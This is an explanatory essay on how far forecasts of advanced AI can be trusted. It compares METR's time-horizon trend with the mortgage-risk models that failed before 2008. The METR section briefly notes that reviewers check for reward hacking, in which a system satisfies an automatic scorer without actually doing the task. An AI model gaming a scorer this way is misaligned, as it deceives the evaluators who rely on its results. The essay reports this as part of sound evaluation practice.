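# How Reliable Are Models That Forecast Advanced AI? Short Data, Stale Assumptions, Fat Tails and Hidden Dependencies

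## What AI forecasting models are and four ways they can fail

A forecasting model is an explicit procedure that turns data and assumptions into a date, a quantity or a probability. Researchers, companies and governments use such models to estimate when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach some level of ability, and how much harm it could do once it gets there. Many of the forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with several competing definitions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, use it for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. (Language models drafted most of that review, which the RAND Corporation published; its human authors directed and checked the text.)

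Forecasts differ in what they predict. Some predict a capability level, such as the best score any AI system will reach on a certain test by next June. Others predict when AI will reach a given level. Risk models estimate the probability of some harm, or the size of the loss in lives or money. People who confuse these targets see disagreement between forecasts that are compatible. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between a capability's first existence in a laboratory, its wide deployment, and its measurable effect on the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

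Six types of model produce most of these numbers. Trend extrapolation fits a curve to past measurements and extends it. Compute-based models estimate how much computation ("compute") an advanced system would need and project when developers will have that much. Simulations with feedback add a loop in which AI systems speed up AI research, which in turn yields better AI systems. Expert panels use people instead of equations, so the procedure is to choose respondents, word questions and combine answers. Step-by-step risk models break a catastrophe into a chain of conditions, assign a probability to each and multiply the probabilities. Loss models use the sizes of past losses to estimate how often a larger one will occur.

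Much recent work relies on one measurement, the time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The research organisation METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) introduced it in 2025, using mostly software tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical re-analysis of METR's data, gives a 50% horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The 4 minutes is how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long GPT-4 could work unattended. The doubling time of a horizon, or of any other growing quantity, is how long it takes to double.

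### Parameter uncertainty and model uncertainty

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the values of the numbers in a model, and model uncertainty is doubt about the model's form. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, illustrate the difference with an asteroid that may hit the Earth. Calculating the chance of impact requires the positions, velocities and masses of the two bodies, and these values may be slightly wrong. The calculation may also leave out the other planets or the asteroid's inner structure, and measuring the asteroid's mass more accurately will not show whether those omissions matter. Energy modellers call this second kind structural uncertainty, which *A New Generation of Energy-Economy Modeling at the U.S. Energy Information Administration* (2025) defines as the limited ability of a model's equations to represent the real world.

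AI forecasts contain both kinds of doubt. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model of AI systems that speed up AI research, needs a growth rate for the time horizon. METR's data give a doubling every 196 days over 2019–2025, or every 131 days since 2023. The paper uses the faster rate, on the grounds that it better matches the period in which AI systems have worked on research tasks. A sceptical reader can rerun the model with the slower one. METR's 95% confidence intervals do not overlap: 162 to 223 days for the slower rate and 107 to 161 days for the faster. METR calculates such intervals by resampling its tasks and test runs while assuming an exponential curve, so they leave out any doubt about the curve itself or the year in which the fit should start.

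Even uncertainty about parameters alone grows quickly when a model multiplies growth rates. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply yearly gains from better hardware (1.5 times), more investment (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times) to estimate that "effective compute" grows about 11 times a year, which they round down to 10. If each of the three factors is 20% too high, the estimate of yearly growth is about 1.7 times the true figure, and a five-year forecast is about 15 times the true figure. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, warn that under such growth the mean or median forecast may be of little use for decisions.

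Doubt about the model's form matters most when the model yields a tiny probability. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. As Ord and colleagues observe, that figure holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance in that case, the second term is one in a million, a thousand times the reported one in a billion. With an estimate of 10%, a flaw could just as well mean that the true risk is lower, and the correction would hardly matter anyway. But an estimate of one in a billion is already so close to zero that correcting nearly any error would raise it.

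### Short data

A record is short when its observations are too few, too recent or too similar to separate rival explanations. If someone measures a quantity once a year for four years and gets 1, 2, 4 and 8, steady doubling fits the results perfectly, but an S-curve that levels off at 1,000 fits them almost as well.

| Year | Steady doubling | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
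| 1 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.99 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.94 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

The curves differ by less than 1% through year 3, a gap smaller than most measurement errors, but by year 15 one is more than thirty times the other.

Something like this has happened with METR's record, to which METR fits an exponential curve. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the same horizons, using the 15 models that METR counted as state of the art. The curve's turning point, after which growth slows, fell in June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared. They tested the curve only on the data they had fitted it to, and they acknowledge that the data alone cannot rule out either shape.

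Their particular curve soon looked wrong. An S-curve of this form turns at half its ceiling, and the leading models around June 2025 had horizons of under two hours, so the ceiling can hardly have been above four. That same February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.6, on a revised set of tasks. The estimate is imprecise, and *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but it still makes a four-hour ceiling very hard to defend. An S-curve with a much higher ceiling would fit the longer record about as well as the exponential does, so the general difficulty remains.

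Observations can also share the same sources of error. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) covers a selected sample of 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Only seven had both an estimate of their training compute and a METR time horizon, so a forecaster relating the two has seven data points. Of the 71 quantitative results in the paper's record, 52 came from METR's programme. These share tasks, procedures and fitting choices, and a fault in any of these could shift all 52 results in the same direction. Costa therefore does not count them as 52 independent replications.

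### Stale assumptions

A stale assumption is an input or structural choice that was reasonable when someone built the model but no longer holds. Growth rates are an obvious example. In early 2025, METR estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months, or 196 days. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, kept that figure for the whole period since 2019 but found a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

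If the best system has a five-hour horizon today, the best system a year later will have a horizon of about 18 hours if horizons double every 196 days, or about 86 hours if they double every 89 days. A modeller who assumed 196 days in 2025 was using the best published estimate. But if the faster rate is right, the model's forecast will be too low by a factor of almost five after a year.

Part of the change comes from the tasks, because METR had added, removed and revised some of them. It thinks the new set probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the old tasks. Progress sped up on both sets, but the size of the speedup depends on which one is used.

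Cotra, who works at METR, has described how she used the old rate in a forecast of her own. In mid-January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but she suspected that growth had sped up and raised her median to 24. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 came within weeks, and she moved her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours. She had not used the faster rate from the start because it was still unclear whether the recent rate differed from the long-run one. METR had mentioned a possible speed-up in its original report, but according to *METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026) it was based on only six data points. To avoid stale assumptions, a forecaster has to give weight to the small number of newest observations.

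### Fat tails

In a fat-tailed distribution, extreme outcomes are rare but still frequent enough to dominate the average. The normal distribution, the bell curve that describes adult heights fairly well, has thin tails. About one value in six lies more than one standard deviation (the usual unit of spread) above the average, but only about one in 10^23 lies more than ten standard deviations above it.

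A power law thins out far more slowly. With an exponent of 1.5, the chance that a loss exceeds x is proportional to x^−1.5, so a loss ten times larger is only about 32 times rarer (10^1.5 is 31.6). If losses above $1 billion come once in ten years, losses above $10 billion come about once in 320 years and losses above $100 billion once in 10,000 years. Despite their rarity, the largest 1% of losses cause about 22% of all the damage, whereas the tallest 1% of people account for barely more than 1% of all the height.

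Thirty years of such records would hold perhaps three losses above $1 billion, most likely all of modest size. Their average will usually be too low, and it will jump when a very large loss occurs. A modeller who fits a bell curve to the three will also get a tiny probability for a $100 billion loss. That low probability comes from the choice of curve, because three modest losses contain almost no information about losses a hundred times their size.

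### Hidden dependencies

A hidden dependency is a link between events, inputs or forecasters that the modeller has left out. Suppose two safeguards each fail 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. Now suppose a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a common cause that disables both. The common cause occurs 1 time in 1,000, and the remaining failures, 9 in 1,000 for each safeguard, coincide by chance about 8 times in 100,000. In total, both safeguards fail together about 1 time in 925, nearly eleven times as often as if their failures were independent.

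Aircraft engineers must account for causes of this sort. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015), which describes software for safety analysis, gives the example of debris from a burst engine, which can knock out several components at once. Reliability engineers call the share of a component's failures that have a common cause the beta factor. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives 1% to 10% as typical for well-designed redundant equipment, with higher values where the components share their environment, design or maintenance. With a beta factor of 1%, the two safeguards fail together about 1 time in 5,000, twice the independent rate. At 50%, they fail together about 1 time in 199, and the second safeguard adds much less protection than an independent one would.

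The beta factor is hard to estimate. Engineers generally have plenty of information about how often a component fails but very little about how many of those failures are shared, according to *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013). In the example above, the joint failure rate depends mostly on the beta factor, which has the least evidence behind it.

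Forecasts can have common causes too. Sarma and colleagues note that expert surveys, prediction markets (where people bet on outcomes) and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and they regard agreement between independent methods as a stronger signal than any one method. They also write that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. These shared influences weaken the signal, though it is unclear by how much. If the survey respondents, bettors and modellers have all been looking at METR's chart, their agreement partly reflects that single piece of evidence.

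### Why AI forecasts are hard to check

Weather forecasters learn by the next morning whether it rained. After enough forecasts, anyone can judge their calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, it should rain after about a fifth of the forecasts that gave a 20% chance of rain. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can't be checked this way, because it has not arrived and will arrive at most once. A good record on other questions is only a limited substitute. Sarma and colleagues caution that forecasters who are well calibrated on short, well-specified questions may be poorly calibrated on long, vague ones.

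One substitute is re-analysis, in which other researchers fit a different model to the same data, as Ge and colleagues did. This shows how much of a forecast comes from the modeller's choices, but not which choice was right, since several models may fit the past data equally well.

Forecasts of intermediate milestones can be checked sooner. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition math problems. They expected 12.7%, and many considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts the contest and describes the forecast as a dramatic underestimate of progress. Such a miss is good evidence of how well the forecasters judged the pace of progress over a year, but weak evidence about a date decades away,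 which depends on whether that pace lasts.

Modellers can test a forecasting model without waiting for new results by running a backtest, which compares forecasts made using only the data available at the time with what later happened. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of software, backtests a trend in time horizons. It fits the trend only to leading AI models released before what it calls the coding-agent break, then compares the trend's predictions with the time horizons of later models. The study adds that this test cannot validate the future path. The trend might still change after passing every backtest.

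Unlike AI forecasting, comparable fields have outcomes to check their models against. Engineers can count how often redundant equipment has failed together. In finance, banks and rating agencies used models to judge American mortgage risk, and after the crisis of 2007 and 2008, investigators could compare each assumption in those models with what had happened.

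## Mortgage-risk models before 2008

Before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, American banks pooled home loans into mortgage-backed securities, which pay investors out of the borrowers' monthly payments. Each security was divided into tranches. The top tranche was paid first, and the bottom one took the first losses. Rating agencies graded the tranches from AAA, the safest, down through AA, A and BBB to lower grades. BBB tranches were hard to sell, so banks pooled them into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which had tranches of their own. Most of a typical CDO was rated AAA, although its pool consisted largely of BBB tranches.

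The rating agencies' justification was diversification. They believed that if one security went bad, a second had only a very small chance of going bad at the same time, according to *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report. But when house prices fell, the securities went bad together. MacKenzie (2011), in *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that CDOs made of such securities lost $290 billion, the largest single category of loss in a crisis that cost $1.4 trillion.

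### Value at risk and the Gaussian copula

Value at risk is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a stated share of days, often one in a hundred. In a simple version, a bank calculates what today's portfolio would have gained or lost on each of the last 1,000 trading days. It then finds the loss that only the ten worst days exceeded. That loss, say $10 million, is the bank's value at risk. The figure does not show how far losses on those ten days exceeded $10 million.

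Other versions use a formula instead of a count. *Prudence is knowing that not all swans are white*, by the economist John Kay, describes one that JPMorgan published in the 1990s. It combines the riskiness of each asset with the relationships between the assets. An umbrella shop and an ice-cream stand are each risky businesses, but someone who owns both has a fairly steady income.

For a pool of loans, the important question is how many will default together. The Gaussian copula reduces the answer to one number, a correlation:

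1. Give each loan a probability of default, say 2%.
2. Give each borrower a score, √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Z. M stands for the state of the economy and is the same for everyone, while Z is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a bell curve.
3. Count a borrower as defaulting if the score falls below −2.05, which happens 2% of the time.
4. Draw new values of M and Z many times and record how many borrowers default in each draw.

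The correlation ρ sets how much of each score comes from the shared economy. Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist, built the first such model in finance between 1987 and 1991, and found an exact formula for a very large pool of identical loans. Applied to loans with a 2% default probability, his formula gives these results:

| Correlation | Chance that over 20% of loans default | Chance that over 50% default |
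|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | practically zero | practically zero |
| 0.3 | 1 in 146 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 51 | 1 in 540 |
| 0.8 | 1 in 33 | 1 in 92 |

In every row, 2% of the loans default on average. But an AAA tranche loses money only when a large part of the pool fails, so its rating depends heavily on the correlation. *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2013) reports that Vasicek had almost no data from which to estimate the correlation. Around 2000, David Li extended the approach to model when borrowers default, not just whether they do. He took the mathematics from actuaries who had studied how one spouse's death raises the other's chance of dying.

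### Predicted and realised defaults

The rating agency Standard & Poor's put its assumptions into a program for rating collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). MacKenzie compares the three-year default probabilities the program used in June 2006 with the default record through July 2009 of securities issued from 2005 to 2007 and backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit).

| Rating | Assumed default probability | Realised default rate | Realised ÷ assumed |
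|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% | 12 |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% | 194 |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% | 332 |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% | 115 |

The periods do not match exactly, since some of these securities were more than three years old by July 2009 and others were newer, but this mismatch cannot explain errors of a hundredfold or more.

AAA tranches of the original mortgage securities mostly survived, though many lost their rating. CDOs did far worse. Over 40% of the mortgage-type CDOs issued in the first half of 2006 had an "event of default", which typically means that the value of a CDO's pool has fallen below the face value of the tranches that started out as AAA. The share was over 70% for those issued in the second half of 2006 and over 80% for those issued in 2007.

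### Default histories from a rising market

Mortgage securities had rarely defaulted, so Standard & Poor's had little data for estimating their default probabilities. It took the probabilities for corporate debt, which had defaulted more often, and scaled them to fit the limited history of mortgage securities.

The data behind mortgage-risk models before 2008 contained no substantial nationwide fall in house prices, because the United States had not had one since the Great Depression, only sharp regional falls. While prices rise, a borrower who cannot keep up the payments can often sell the house or refinance, so even a risky loan may never default. Default rates from those years are therefore a poor guide to how often the same borrowers will default when prices fall.

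The loans had changed too, as lenders relaxed their standards. *Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) reports that about 75% of the mortgages behind these CDOs dated from 2005 and 2006. These loans were made near the top of the market, and nobody had observed how they performed in a downturn. By the end of 2009, about 16% of subprime mortgages were in foreclosure and another 25% were behind on payments.

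### Correlations from calm years

Standard & Poor's assumed a correlation of 0.3 between mortgage securities of the same type. One of MacKenzie's interviewees recalled that the agency had tried to estimate the figure but had data on too few defaults, so it reused the number for companies in the same industry. This looked cautious at the time, because an analysis of losses on American mortgage pools from 1995 to 2002 had found an average correlation of only 0.06. But in 2003 Mark Adelson, an analyst of such securities, argued that the industry's methods ignored how correlation can rise in a downturn.

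The agencies also counted the benefit of diversification twice. A BBB tranche is already a claim on a large pool of mortgages from many places. Pooling evens out individual misfortunes such as a lost job, leaving mostly the risk of events that hit all the borrowers at once. Combining a hundred BBB tranches does little to reduce that risk, because they are all exposed to it.

Around 2006, specialists at one agency applied Vasicek's model to the underlying mortgages. They found that a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 between individual mortgages implied a correlation of about 0.8 between BBB tranches. In the 2% example above, raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.8 makes the failure of half the pool about 120 times as likely. The specialists knew their method was crude, and another group was responsible for rating these CDOs, so they never wrote up the result. Another interviewee told MacKenzie that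 even a correlation of 0.5 would have made it unprofitable to create CDOs from BBB tranches.

### Tails inferred from ordinary days

In 2007 David Viniar, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, said that his bank had seen 25-standard-deviation events on several days in a row. On a bell curve, the chance of one such loss on a given day is below 1 in 10^137. Kay (2015) replies in *It's too risky to rely on financial risk models* that such things do not occur. Instead, the wholesale money markets had broken down, which the bank's models did not cover.

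Kay wrote his column after a similar shock in January 2015, when Switzerland abandoned the Swiss franc's peg to the euro. Viniar's successor called the result a 20-standard-deviation event. Some banks had estimated the franc's volatility using data from the years of the peg, which kept daily movements small. The peg was very likely to end eventually, even though it was unlikely to end on any particular day.

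Kay concludes that extreme outcomes come much more often from "off-model" events than from events the model rated as very unlikely. He relies on striking cases rather than a count, so "much more often" is a judgement. But it is consistent with the argument of Ord and colleagues that the chance of a flaw in a model can far outweigh a tiny probability the model produces.

In *When risk models hallucinate*, Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, explains why risk models are weakest at the extremes. No instrument measures financial risk the way a thermometer measures temperature, so every risk figure comes from a model and has to be inferred from past prices. Nearly all of those prices come from ordinary days, which the model fits well. Its figure for a rare event comes from extending that fit to a range with few or no observations.

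In *The one-in-a-thousand-day problem*, Danielsson adds that models fitted to 999 normal days cannot forecast the likelihood of a crisis or its course. More data from normal days would not help. Data from earlier crises are of limited help, because people guard against the cause of the last crisis and the next one tends to start elsewhere. *Blame the models* (Danielsson, 2008) found that the most common value-at-risk models gave very inconsistent results even for ordinary days.

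### Losses linked through lenders, insurers and forced sales

A copula with a fixed correlation can represent borrowers who suffer from the same recession, but it leaves out how one firm's losses cause another's. In June 2007 the bank Merrill Lynch seized $850 million of CDOs from two failing hedge funds and found it could sell them for only about 20% of face value. Accounting rules required banks to value many such holdings at market prices, so low prices led to losses even at banks that had sold nothing. Critics of those rules argue that these losses made banks cut lending, which left borrowers unable to refinance and caused further defaults.

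Insurance failed for the same reason as the securities. The insurer AIG had promised to cover losses on CDOs, and write-downs of $33.2 billion on those promises brought it close to bankruptcy. Banks that had bought its protection were relying on a company that would run out of money in the same conditions that would require it to pay them. MacKenzie reports that banks bore at least half of the $290 billion in CDO losses and insurers another 20% to 25%.

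The ratings may also have made the loans worse. By 2005 and 2006, CDOs were buying about 90% of new BBB tranches of subprime securities. They had displaced investors and insurers who used to examine the loans closely, so lenders could sell weaker loans. MacKenzie considers this a plausible hypothesis, though looser lending had other causes. Danielsson's *Perceived and actual risk* (2022) describes a related pattern in which the risk that models estimate and the true risk tend to move in opposite directions, for instance during a price bubble.

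### The case for blaming the users

*Recipe for Disaster* (Salmon, 2009), a popular account, held Li's formula partly responsible for the collapse, while noting that its users had largely ignored warnings about its limits. Others put more of the blame on those users and their incentives. Issuers paid the rating agencies and could switch to a more lenient one.

Griffin and Tang found that one agency had adjusted its CDO ratings beyond what its own model supported. Before April 2007, 91.2% of its AAA tranches met only its AA standard. If the agency had followed its model and standards, it would have rated the tranches BBB on average.

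The same copula also did much less damage where the agencies applied it differently. To rate CDOs made from tranches of other corporate CDOs, analysts pooled all the underlying debts and ran the model on the pool. They counted diversification only once, and the market for these CDOs stayed far smaller. For mortgage CDOs, one group rated the mortgage securities and another used those ratings as its input.

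Incentives explain only part of the failure. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS kept large amounts of the supposedly safest tranches and suffered some of the greatest losses, and the inquiry commission concluded that they had believed their own models. Standard & Poor's chose its 0.3 figure in 2001, when subprime mortgages typically made up only 30% to 40% of a CDO's pool. Its mortgage assumptions also gave even BBB-rated securities a default probability below 1%, so following the model faithfully would still have badly misinformed investors.

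In *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*, the chief executive of the rating agency Moody's defended its work. He said that Moody's had steadily raised its loss expectations between 2003 and 2006, and that a top-rated bond backed by a 2006 pool would lose money only if more than half the mortgages defaulted and only half of each home's appraised value was recovered. The low default rate of AAA mortgage tranches partly supports his defense, but CDOs built from BBB tranches had no comparable protection against losses.

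The errors were in the correlation, the default histories and the decision to rate in two stages, not in the copula's algebra, which was sound. These inputs and design choices are as much a part of a forecasting model as its equations.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI forecasters also extrapolate from a single set of conditions. METR's time-horizon record covers years of fast-growing investment, much as the mortgage record covered years of rising house prices, and neither shows what happens when those conditions change. Both fields also have shared inputs. The agencies' second group relied on the first group's ratings, and most of the results in Costa's record come from METR's programme.

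But banks had far more data, including thousands of daily price movements and repeated defaults by companies and homeowners. Nobody has yet observed the arrival of AGI or a catastrophe caused by it. Even with this data, the banks' models were weakest at the extremes. A risk model for AI catastrophes must also estimate losses that nobody has observed, but from a much shorter record of ordinary losses.

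The likely direction of error also differs. Rating agencies earned fees from issuers who wanted high ratings, so their mistakes tended to understate the risk. AI forecasters have more varied incentives, and the mortgage case gives no reason to think they place AGI too late rather than too early.

Specialists could have found the worst error in the mortgage models before the crash by going back to the underlying mortgages. The data and the formula that gave a correlation of 0.8 were both available in 2006. AI forecasters have no comparable data to check their models against.

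## METR's time-horizon trend

METR turns each AI system's test results into a time horizon, then fits a line to the horizons by release date. Forecasters use the horizons and the slope of the line to gauge how capable AI is and how fast it is improving. Several well-known forecasts, including the AI 2027 scenario, build on this trend.

### From test results to a horizon

METR's current test set, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. An automatic scorer marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.

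METR first estimates how long each task takes a person. It pays skilled professionals to do timed attempts, typically about four people per task. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. METR could not get valid human times for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reports that METR used an expert's figure for those tasks instead.

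Each AI system then attempts every task several times. In March 2026, METR said eight attempts were typical, but its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists six. Reviewers also look for reward hacking, in which a system satisfies the scorer without doing the task as intended.

METR fits a curve to each system's results. The curve gives the probability p that the system passes a task of length t:

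p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

The fit selects the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Putting p = 0.8 into the formula and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's figures imply an h of 12 hours and a β of about 0.6, which puts the 80% horizon at about 71 minutes. With a steeper slope of β = 1, a system with the same 12-hour horizon would have an 80% horizon of three hours.

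Tasks in the same family resemble each other, so METR gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a family with one task, instead of 16 times.

METR uses a bootstrap to get a 95% interval. It randomly resamples the task families, allowing repeats, then does the same with the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task, and refits the curve. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a note for METR on the method's limits, a co-author of the original paper admitted having no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

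Even if a model's time horizon were known precisely, the model would not have a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### METR's stress tests

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected an error in its curve fitting. The fit had penalised large values of β, a technique called regularisation, which made every curve slightly too flat. A flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length for the strongest systems, so the error had inflated their horizons. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

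Later that month METR published a broader set of checks focused on Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was the longest at the time and therefore the most sensitive to the choice of method.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 11 h 59 min |
| All results on tasks under 15 minutes changed to passes | about 9 h |
| One slope for all AI systems | about 8 h 20 min |
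| Correction for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, better results on easy tasks surprisingly lower the 50% horizon. AI systems occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them. If β were 1 and the horizon 12 hours, the curve would predict a 99.9% success rate on one-minute tasks, so even a few failures would make it a much worse fit. With β at 0.6, the predicted rate is 98%, and the same failures are much less surprising. The easy failures therefore flatten the fitted curve, which makes it fall more slowly among the long tasks too and reach 50% later. When METR changed the short-task results to passes, the curve became steeper. The 50% horizon fell by a quarter, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

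METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the success rates. For recent systems, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR compared the methods by fitting each curve with one task family left out, then predicting the results on that family. Giving all AI systems the same slope produced the best predictions, which suggests that there are too few data to estimate a separate slope for each.

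*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reached the same conclusion about the slope, and also relaxed METR's assumption that every tenfold increase in task length is an equal step in difficulty. In the re-analysis, difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rises steadily outside that range. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

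#### A few public tasks

About 15% of the tasks are public, so an AI developer could in principle have trained on them. Excluding the public tasks changed most systems' 50% horizons by 5% to 10%, but cut Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%.

Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five tasks that involve optimising something, such as machine-learning code. On four of the five, Claude Opus 4.5 had passed between 0% and 50% of its attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 passed between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. The scores look legitimate, and Claude Opus 4.6 seems to be especially good at optimisation. But a handful of tasks of one type accounted for almost five hours of a 12-hour horizon.

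#### Noisy task lengths

METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four, but the bootstrap treats all the lengths as exact.

Noise of this kind inflates the top of the range. If 20 tasks all truly take eight hours but METR estimates some at 15 or 20 hours, a system that passes those appears to have done harder work than it has. METR tried capping all lengths at eight hours, which lowered recent horizons by 10% to 15%. It also added extra noise to the data, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to a data set with no noise. This gave the 7 hours 38 minutes in the table, but the method is rough, and METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

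Every change in the table lowers the estimate, and the last row is almost exactly at the bottom of the 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. But ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that horizons rose by 28% to 47% after counting people's failed attempts at the tasks. METR ignores these attempts because people often fail for reasons unrelated to a task's difficulty, though someone who gives up after ten hours may still be evidence that the task takes longer than that.

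After the March checks, METR's main worry was still the selection of tasks. Choosing different tasks could plausibly halve or double a horizon. The interval already includes that uncertainty, which is much of the reason it is so wide.

### The top of the task suite

To find the task length at which a system fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks on which the system fails. METR reported that its January 2026 update raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By February, it described even the expanded set as nearly saturated.

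That spring, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and none takes more than 30 hours. When METR added the model to its chart on 8 May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

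The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. A statistician who works with METR said that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who completed them. The lengths of the rest are estimates.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that the ceiling exists only because METR's headline figure uses a 50% success threshold, and that the test set has plenty of room left at 80% and more at 95%. He also considers 50% a poor standard for a technology whose main weakness is reliability. METR publishes 80% horizons, but it reads them off the same two-parameter curve, so they are not independent measurements. Higher thresholds require far more data. The METR co-author estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, more than the whole test set now contains. If just 2% of the tasks were broken,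 a perfect system would score 98% and appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

The ceiling also makes it harder to tell whether progress has sped up. METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, argued that the jump could be real or a statistical artefact, and quoted METR's David Rein, who called the measurement "extremely noisy".

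### From horizons to a doubling time

METR plots the logarithm of each system's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. Each doubling adds the same amount on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means the horizon grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. The slope gives the doubling time. METR does not use release dates to calculate the horizons, so the calculation does not build in the growth.

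Two models illustrate how the doubling time is calculated. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of 4 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of 12 hours. That is a 180-fold increase, or about 7.5 doublings, in 1,059 days, which works out to one doubling every 141 days.

METR's fits use more systems and give doubling times of 196 days for the data since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Shorter windows make the result more sensitive to errors in individual horizons. The table below repeats the two-point calculation from both GPT-4 and o1, using the estimated horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 and the two ends of its interval. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and it had a horizon of 40 minutes.

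| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Doubling time since GPT-4 | Doubling time since o1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 168 days | 143 days |
| 12 hours | 141 days | 102 days |
| 66 hours | 106 days | 64 days |

Growth since o1 looks much faster than growth since GPT-4 if the horizon is 12 hours, but most of the difference disappears if it is 5.3 hours. METR's fits are steadier because they use many systems, but starting a fit in 2024 still gives the newest and least certain horizons a lot of influence.

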